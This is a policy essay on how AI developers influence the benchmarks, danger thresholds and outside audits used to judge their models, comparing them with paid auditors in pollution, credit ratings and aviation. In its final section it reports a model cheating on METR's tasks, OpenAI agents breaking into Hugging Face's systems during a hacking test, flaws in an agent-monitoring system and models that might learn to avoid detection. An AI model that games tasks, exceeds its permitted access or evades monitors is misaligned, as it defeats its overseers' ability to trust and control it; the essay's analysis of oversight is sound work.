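Once officials have decided which AI risks to examine, developers do much of the work of deciding how to measure them and pay for some of the rest. This influence is easy to overlook because a test score looks like a neutral fact.

A test becomes a policy criterion through four decisions. Suppose a government wants to restrict models that could break into computer networks. Someone chooses the capability to test, such as attacks on companies rather than on home computers. Someone writes 50 tasks, and someone sets the danger level at 40 correct answers. If a model solves 41, someone has to decide whether it is dangerous or the tasks were too easy, and whoever decides this can override the other three decisions.

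Different people make these decisions for different tests:

| Test | Who picks the capability | Who writes the tasks | Who sets the danger level | Who decides what a result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark | Epoch AI, with OpenAI's money | Mathematicians | Nobody | Epoch AI and the developers that quote their scores |
| Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard | Its operators | Members of the public | Nobody | Developers, investors and journalists |
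| Companies' safety frameworks | The company | Mostly the company | The company | The company, sometimes after an outside review |
| The EU's code of practice | The code's authors, for four risks | The company and outside evaluators | The company | The company, under the AI Office's supervision |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | The institute | The institute | Nobody | The company, when it decides on a release |

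Outsiders now choose some of the capabilities to test and write some of the tasks, but the company sets the danger level in every row that has one.

### OpenAI's money and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. Mathematicians had written hundreds of new problems for it, and the best models solved fewer than 2 percent. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 percent. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed in a note added to its paper that OpenAI had supported the work. Some of the mathematicians had not known this when they wrote their problems.

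OpenAI had commissioned the problems and could see most of the questions and answers. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted in January 2025 that it should have been more open. He said Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and Epoch was withholding some material from OpenAI to check scores independently.

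The public version of o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. That doesn't prove OpenAI had cheated. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different set of problems, and the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December. But a company with the answers could gain an advantage without training on them, for instance by using the problems to choose between versions of a model, and outsiders can't rule this out on the basis of a verbal promise.

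Hard benchmarks are expensive, and developers have the money and a reason to want them. Epoch could have avoided most of the trouble by naming its funder at the start and keeping more of the answers to itself. It now has other funding, including the $68 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which should make it easier to refuse a contract that requires secrecy.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

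Companies can also gain an advantage on a benchmark they did not pay for. On Chatbot Arena, anyone can enter a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators calculate each model's score from its wins and losses, adjusted for the strength of its opponents.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers, between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the operators let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before releasing Llama 4.

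Choosing the highest of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If there are 27 such versions and chance typically moves each score up or down by 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after the release would correct much of this error, but the company would still have learned what voters like.

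The large developers also received more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI got 20.4 percent of the Arena's data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open models together got 29.7 percent. In their experiments, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The gain on the leaderboard might be smaller, because ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters.

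Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. They began asking questions in November 2024 because they thought the operators were showing one of Cohere's models to too few voters. They disclose this and acknowledge that the problems may have built up gradually as the operators made concessions to large providers.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, denied that it was unfair and disputed some of the calculations. It said that any provider could submit more models, and that a company was not treated unfairly just because another chose to submit more tests. It also saw no sense in publishing scores for models that the public could not yet try. This is a fair reason to delay publishing a score, but it does not justify letting a company discard it permanently. Singh and colleagues proposed that the operators publish every score and limit each provider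 to, say, three private versions at a time.

A company wants a high score on a leaderboard but usually wants a low one on a test for dangerous capabilities, because a high score on that test may oblige it to delay a release or pay for more safeguards. A developer that ran such a test 27 times in private, with different instructions or time limits, could report only the run in which its model looked least capable, so a regulator needs to know about every run.

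### OpenAI's verdict on a coding benchmark

In 2024 OpenAI helped produce SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that it selected from a larger academic benchmark. OpenAI also used the benchmark in its safety framework to help judge how well a model could work autonomously. In February 2026 it announced that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

OpenAI audited the 138 problems that models failed most often and found that at least 59.4 percent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Epoch AI reached a similar judgement in September, rating the benchmark "Flawed".

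The evidence for dropping the benchmark was therefore good. But OpenAI competed on the benchmark and also chose when to audit it, which problems to check and when to withdraw its support. It audited only problems that models often failed, so it looked for tests that made models seem worse than they were and would mostly have missed tests that accepted wrong solutions. A government that wrote a benchmark into a rule would need someone without a model of their own to decide when the benchmark had stopped working.

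### How companies define a danger threshold

The danger thresholds in companies' safety frameworks are often harder to measure than performance on benchmarks, which usually produce a number. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a "High" threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches it if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI has to estimate how much such an assistant would have helped in 2024, and then judge whether its model helps as much.

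Anthropic's threshold for automated research looks more exact. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet it. One is to build a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to double the pace of progress, which Anthropic defines as making two years of progress at the baseline rate in one year. For the doubling to count, it must be plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of it, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

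Anthropic still has to choose a measure of progress, set the baseline and estimate how much of the change is due to AI. These choices can matter more than the data. It measures progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* describes how Anthropic estimated its pace after testing Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. If the faster period began with Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times. If it began with the next model, Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times. The threshold is 2, so whether Anthropic would have been just below it or far above it depends on which model is chosen as the start. The higher figure depends heavily on one jump over about two months, which is a good reason to distrust it.

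### Two measurements of Anthropic's pace

Between August and November 2026, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published several assessments of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models:

| Date | Document | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Progress had accelerated, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| September | Anthropic's report on its Opus 5.5 model | At least 1.5 times |
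| By early November | Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | About 2 times, and plausibly 1.3 or 3 |
| 9 November | Anthropic's report on its Mythos 5.2 model | This model had not met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic's stock-market filing | Anthropic had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models |

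Anthropic had been losing confidence in its own answer. According to Benzinga (2026), it said in August that its most concrete tests no longer captured its models' improvement. METR (2026) had written in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey had too few respondents and badly framed questions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's index scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

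Part of the gap between METR's figure and Anthropic's 1.7 comes from the choice of models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not yet released. Outsiders usually can't see a company's newest internal models, which may be the best evidence that its progress is accelerating.

METR's figure of 1.9 also covers acceleration from every cause, while Anthropic's threshold depends partly on how much of it is due to AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. If the effects simply add up, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (80 percent of the 0.9 increase is 0.72). Anthropic could then have said truthfully that AI had not doubled its progress, even though its progress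 had nearly doubled. But its policy requires only that AI account for a substantial part of a doubling, so the gap between 1.7 and 1.9 would not by itself keep Anthropic below the threshold.

METR and Anthropic's policy also use different baselines. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The policy requires Anthropic to compare its pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. If progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, which METR thinks possible, METR's comparison exaggerates the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4 times.

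Benchmarks may also not reflect progress in general. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks that a computer can mark, and models may be improving more slowly at messier work. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect, saying that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

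Anthropic's estimates of 1.5 and 1.7 both fall within METR's confidence interval, so the two organisations did not clearly disagree about the size of the acceleration in the autumn. They disagreed more about the summer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted by Scripps News. METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

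The uncertainty in these estimates is many times larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. When the evidence is this close, the result depends on who decides and what they do when in doubt. Anthropic waited until November, though a cautious regulator might have acted in August.

### What happened when Anthropic met its threshold

Anthropic's determination of 10 November is evidence against the suspicion that companies will never admit to crossing the thresholds they set. The company based the determination on its expectations, without waiting for proof from its released models, and made it while preparing to sell shares to the public. The determination did not simply reverse the previous day's report, which covered a single model.

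Anthropic published the news in an amended prospectus, and Zinner could find no separate announcement on its news or policy pages. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. METR could not provide these details because Anthropic had a right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it used that right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

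Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a good reason not to publish research methods, but a weaker reason to withhold a forecast of the overall pace, since rivals may learn little from it about how to match that pace.

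Anthropic also decides what happens once the threshold is reached. Its policy no longer contains a firm promise to pause. It includes plans to record critical development work, use AI to watch for misconduct by people and AI systems, and test the company's models' behaviour more systematically. Anthropic recommends stronger measures for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". After the determination, it said it was still evaluating the implications.

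The filing shows how other laws can affect a safety threshold. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits, so its lawyers have a reason to check safety claims carefully. In its first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already happened. Investors therefore got a franker account of a safety problem, even though securities law is designed to protect their money rather than public safety.

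### When the law tells a company to follow its own framework

California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, but the developer still writes the framework. Suppose one developer's framework bars the release of a model that solves at least 20 of 50 hacking tasks, while another's sets the limit at 45. If each developer releases a model that solves 30, only the first has broken the law, even though the models are equally dangerous.

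A law that holds AI developers to their own safety frameworks can punish a company for writing a cautious one. A developer can reduce its legal risk by choosing a high or vague threshold, and it can revise its framework later if it publishes the changes and its reasons. The EU also lets companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but the Commission can order a company to reduce a risk even if the company has fully followed its framework.

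There are good arguments for letting developers write the first draft. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) compares specific rules with safety cases, in which a developer presents a structured argument that its system is safe enough. Officials may struggle to specify good safety practices, and their rules may go out of date. Developers know more and can adapt faster. But if officials only review what companies submit, they may come to depend on the industry for information and build less expertise of their own. Judging a safety case is also more subjective than checking a rule, which gives officials more room to favour a company.

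### The argument that safety techniques hold off regulation

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue more broadly in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies use protective technologies to influence the law. They say a company can use techniques such as encryption or synthetic data (artificial data that stands in for real people's records) to argue that an existing law does not apply to its product. It can also use safety tests and alignment techniques to steer lawmakers towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

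If Yew and Judge are right, companies can be expected to cite their own safety work when they oppose rules, and to resist outside checks on it. Some companies have done so. Anthropic drew on its experience with its own framework when it asked California to let developers decide what their safety protocols contained, and SB 53 later took that approach. Google told the EU that independent testing was preferable but opposed making outside assessment mandatory.

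Other evidence fits their argument less well. People who want stricter rules have drawn some of their best material from safety tests. After METR published its assessment, thezvi, a prominent commentator on AI, urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version. The EU's binding duty to test advanced models would also have little effect if nobody had developed the tests. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, his main objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, not that the companies' own safeguards made it unnecessary.

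A technique can protect people and also help a company argue against a law, so evidence that it works does not refute Yew and Judge, and a company's political use of it does not make it useless. To show capture, a critic would need a case in which officials dropped or weakened a rule because a company offered its own tests instead, and those tests protected the public less than the rule would have. SB 53 comes close to meeting the first condition, given the influence of Anthropic's proposal, but nobody yet knows whether the company-written frameworks will work worse than the stricter duties in SB 1047 would have.

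Legislators could let developers propose the test tasks, require them to report every run, and give a public body the power to set the danger threshold. This would use the companies' expertise without requiring legislators to write every test themselves, and companies would no longer decide how much danger the public should accept.

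## Auditors paid by the companies they audit: evidence from other industries

An outside auditor that checks an AI developer's tests has a reason to be lenient if the developer chooses and pays it. AI companies have only recently begun to pay for such checks (Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture, for example), so there is little evidence yet of how payment affects the findings. For decades, other industries have relied on auditors paid by the companies they audit, and researchers have measured the results.

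### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution in three seasons and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

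The system still worked badly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit. A proper audit would have cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors apparently reported measurements they hadn't taken.

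The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010, on 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half the plants at random for the new system, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. The researchers had raised the money for the study, so the plants did not pay.
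- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also rechecked some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. These auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, low enough to be legal but not low enough to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal.

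The new system reduced such false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come merely from better auditors joining the scheme. Some false reporting probably continued, because 39 percent of particle readings under the new system still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the rechecks.

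A separate survey, about six months after the last audits, found that average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This fits the regulator's record of threatening closure or cutting off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant was slightly over a limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. More honest audits seem to have changed a plant's behaviour mainly when the regulator was likely to act on them.

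The experiment cannot show which part of the package mattered most, because every plant under the new system got all of it. Testing each part separately would have required splitting the 473 plants into too many groups. The timing offers some evidence about the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution had been falling at these plants, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. But the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so something else that changed that year might explain the jump. The parts also depend on each other. Rechecks do less good if a lenient auditor still attracts more clients, and random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

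Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the package cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. Gujarat adopted a version statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns the auditors, and plants pay a fixed cost. Academic auditors do the rechecks, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the research. The statewide scheme might work less well than the two-year experiment. Duflo and colleagues warned that over a longer period the people doing the rechecks might begin to collude with the auditors.

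### A simple model of the auditor's choice

Suppose an auditor cares only about money. It will report truthfully if the chance that someone catches a false report, multiplied by what the auditor would then lose, is greater than what the false report is worth to it. When the client chooses the auditor, a false report is worth roughly as much as keeping the client:

chance of detection × loss if detected > value of keeping the client

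Suppose an audit firm will lose a $200,000 contract if it reports a serious problem. If it hides the problem, it has a 5 percent chance of being caught and losing $1 million in fines and business. The expected loss from hiding the problem is $50,000, so the firm makes more money by lying. Honesty would be more profitable if the chance of detection rose above 20 percent or the loss rose above $4 million.

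Each reform changes a different part of this calculation:

| Reform | Chance of detection | Loss if detected | Expected loss | Gain from lying | More profitable report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | $1 million | $50,000 | $200,000 | False |
| Frequent rechecks | 25% | $1 million | $250,000 | $200,000 | True |
| Heavier fines | 5% | $5 million | $250,000 | $200,000 | True |
| $200,000 accuracy bonus alone | 5% | $1.2 million | $60,000 | $200,000 | False |
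| Random assignment and a fixed fee from a pool | 5% | $1 million | $50,000 | $20,000 | True |

In the last row, the client can no longer dismiss the auditor, so the auditor gains from lying only if the client offers a bribe, here $20,000. A bribe of more than $50,000 would make lying profitable again, which is a reason to combine assignment with rechecks. The bonus also needs rechecks, because by itself it adds only $10,000 to the expected loss, but with a 25 percent chance of detection it would add $50,000.

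The model leaves out auditors who are unintentionally biased. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. Fines would do little to correct a bias that an auditor doesn't notice, but having someone other than the client choose the auditor might prevent the close relationship that causes it.

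### Credit ratings that borrowers pay for

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. Investors once paid for these ratings, but the two largest American agencies switched to charging the companies whose bonds they rated, Moody's in 1970 and Standard and Poor's (S&P) in July 1974.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P followed Moody's in charging issuers. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged them too, S&P's ratings rose to the same level. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

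Because Moody's rated the same bonds, a general improvement in the bond market cannot explain the change. But higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, since a company that pays an agency may share more private information with it. There is some evidence that issuer-paid ratings became relatively better at predicting defaults after the switch.

Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found stronger evidence of favouritism in loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's rating. Under Disney's $2.25 billion credit facility from 2005, for example, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing extra, but a further downgrade to A- would have cost it up to $225,000 a year. A one-standard-deviation increase in the cost of a downgrade made a downgrade about 26 percent less likely in any quarter. Such costs would not affect the decisions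 of an agency that ignored its clients' interests. The effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients. It also appeared after a sharp fall in commodity prices, when the affected companies could hardly have hidden their problems from the agencies.

Banks that made these loans charged more when the agency had a stronger conflict of interest, so they seem to have known about the problem. They also sold such loans sooner, to investors such as mutual funds, which demanded less extra interest. The least informed investors therefore probably suffered most.

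Inflated ratings of mortgage securities contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, and governments then tried to improve ratings. Moody's and S&P paid large settlements to the US government and renewed their commitment to accurate ratings. But Herpfer and Maturana found that favouritism in the loans they studied remained largely stable from 2001 to 2016, with no sign that the settlements weakened it.

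The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made credit rating agencies more liable for their ratings. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, found no evidence that corporate bond ratings became more accurate. Agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. Jones, Alsakka and colleagues found a similar pattern in ratings of financial institutions after European reforms, where agencies inflated ratings less but made more unwarranted downgrades.

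The simple model helps explain this, because an agency can avoid heavier penalties for false favourable reports by being too harsh as well as by being more accurate. A law that punished AI evaluators only for missing dangers might likewise encourage them to call safe models dangerous. In Gujarat, by contrast, the bonus depended on matching the rechecks, so it did not reward exaggeration.

Congress also asked for a study of a system in which someone other than the issuer would choose the agencies that rate complex securities. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, examined this system in the *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012). According to the law firm Orrick, they recommended a roundtable as the next step. One difficulty was that issuers could still have hired a second agency if they disliked the assigned agency's rating.

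Having investors pay for credit ratings would not necessarily solve the problem either. An investor who already owns a bond may want it rated highly, and *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes preliminary evidence that such preferences can bias ratings that investors pay for.

### Boeing employees who certified Boeing's aircraft

An auditor employed by the company has even more to lose than one hired on contract. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States, lets some Boeing employees do part of the certification work on its behalf. They know the aircraft well, and the FAA has few engineers of its own.

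The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft's new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), contributed to two crashes. The first, in October 2018, killed 189 people, and the second, in March 2019, killed 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020).

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) listed these Boeing employees' conflicts of interest among its main concerns, along with pressure to produce the aircraft quickly, faulty technical assumptions and Boeing's concealment of crucial information. Its final report also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (quoted in the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). The Democratic majority's staff wrote that report, but the Transportation Department's inspector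 general also found serious problems.

The inspector general concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's guidance also did not adequately cover new technology in existing aircraft models. The FAA agreed to all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that the agency still lacked thorough oversight of the Boeing employees who approved designs.

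The investigations do not prove that independent certifiers would have prevented the crashes. They might have made the same technical mistakes, and nobody can compare the MAX with an identical aircraft that FAA staff certified alone. The case is better evidence of information capture, since the FAA depended on Boeing for its understanding of the software. That dependence also makes a conflict of interest more dangerous, because a regulator that doesn't understand a system is unlikely to notice a misleading assessment of it.

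Government testing did not remove Boeing's influence either. The Senate Commerce Committee found that when the FAA was deciding whether the 737 MAX could fly again, Boeing inappropriately influenced the agency's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

The EU's code of practice lets AI developers skip outside evaluation of a new version of a product if they judge it similarly safe to an older one. Boeing's 737 MAX, a new version of an aircraft that had flown for decades, shows that getting such a judgement wrong can have serious consequences.

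### The overseer that Congress created after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and losses that its auditor had failed to expose. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit corporation that decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine them. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not impose that requirement.

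In terms of the model, the board raised the chance of detection and the loss, but did not change the value of keeping the client. Even this partial reform seems to have made accounts more credible. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett's *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* found that investors responded more strongly to companies' earnings news once oversight began. Oversight started at different times for different companies, depending on their financial years and auditors, so the researchers could separate its effect from other market changes.

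Shroff (2015), in *Credible Financial Statements Help Firms Raise Financing and Increase Investment*, compared similar companies outside the United States. Some had auditors who came under the board's oversight because of their other clients, and the rest had auditors who did not. He found that more credible accounts helped companies raise money and invest more, but cautioned that the effects might differ in the United States, where institutions are stronger.

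Both studies measure how investors and companies responded to oversight, which is less direct than comparing an auditor's readings with a recheck. Investors might have trusted audits more than the improvement in quality justified. But they had money at stake, so their reactions are reasonable evidence that inspections made the accounts more reliable.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Gujarat limited suspended particles to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors and the people who rechecked their readings used the same equipment and procedures, so large and repeated differences were good evidence of false reporting. Accounting standards require more judgement, but an inspector can still use them to conclude that a financial audit was wrong. Investors can check even credit ratings, which are forecasts, because enough borrowers default to show whether an agency was too generous.

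AI safety has no agreed limit on how dangerous a system may be and no agreed way to measure the danger. METR and Anthropic could therefore honestly reach different figures for Anthropic's pace of progress. Evaluators also cannot wait for enough catastrophes to find out whose forecasts were best. In the model's terms, an evaluator who slants a judgement about safety is unlikely to be caught, because nobody can show that the judgement was false, so a larger penalty would do little to deter this.

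Rechecks could still catch some false claims about AI. A second evaluator could repeat a hacking test on the same model, with the same tools and time limit, to check whether the reported score was right. An inspector could check whether a company had disclosed every test run, or whether it had given evaluators the version it later released. Regulators could reward accuracy on these points now, but they could not tell from a correct score whether the model was safe enough to release.

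Random assignment and pooled funding, which some proposals for AI audits include, work by taking away the client's power to choose or dismiss the auditor, so they do not require an agreed limit. They may be harder to arrange in AI than in Gujarat, which had dozens of certified audit firms and hundreds of plants. Only a few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and they need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where learning about a client is expensive. Longer assignments would suit AI, but they would also give evaluators and developers more time to become close.

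Better audits would also need a government able and willing to act on them, as Gujarat's regulator did with the dirtiest plants. Britain's AI institute cannot stop a company from releasing a model, so even an honest report to it might not change what the company does.

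## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with nearly the same access as employees. These evaluators could check much more than outsiders who only test a finished model. But no law sets the terms of their work, so their agreements with the companies they assess determine what they can see and publish.

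### Testing a model just before its release

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its testers. It also said that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 and the final release candidates. Apollo looks for models that secretly work against their developers. As with Britain's AI institute, the company decided when the testers started and how long they had before the launch.

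Anthropic also gave METR internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees for a 2025 review of the company's pilot report on the risks from its models (METR, 2025). In March, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and assessed what the company had removed from the public version. An evaluator with that access can tell readers whether the missing passages matter without revealing them.

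For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. The exercise did not depend on launch dates. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public facts could appear in the public version.

OpenAI had broader power over METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did the work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR said the two sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information. It also said it had not changed its conclusions or tone after the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat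 the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

METR reported that it caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that the model had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person 11 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate rose above 270 hours. METR considered neither figure reliable. OpenAI allowed these unfavorable findings to be published, but readers cannot know whether a company has ever blocked a worse report.

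METR also explained why tests before release were no longer enough. It was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported its model's misbehaviour. But a later model that seemed better behaved might only have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that evaluators could not rule this out without deep access to a company's internal systems.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety non-profits, examine its internal records of the incident.

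The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. According to a Reuters report published in The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, they noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the planned two days had passed.

Three people could not read everything in six days. They wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement and reliability were much worse than a human researcher's, as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also said good methods were lacking for understanding what AI agents do when many work together. The team could check a particular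 claim against the transcripts, but it may have missed episodes that its AI agents overlooked.

OpenAI removed non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

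That admission is the most direct evidence so far that evaluators' need for access affects what they publish. The researchers softened their report without OpenAI having to threaten them. It isn't clear how much milder the report became, and they may have been right that a harsher one would have led other companies to keep outsiders away. An investigator with a legal right to the records would not have had to weigh criticism against future access.

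METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI for another exercise that summer, from 21 July to 11 August, to examine the system that monitors its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but that OpenAI employees accompanied them on site and the company's devices never left the premises. The researchers found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed them, but the researchers had not verified the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what kind of redactions it had made.

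### The pledges and the evaluators' conditions

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would embed outside evaluators and said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would also embed outside evaluators, with "employee-like access", as quoted by Mother Jones. OpenAI later said assessors should have "editorial independence".

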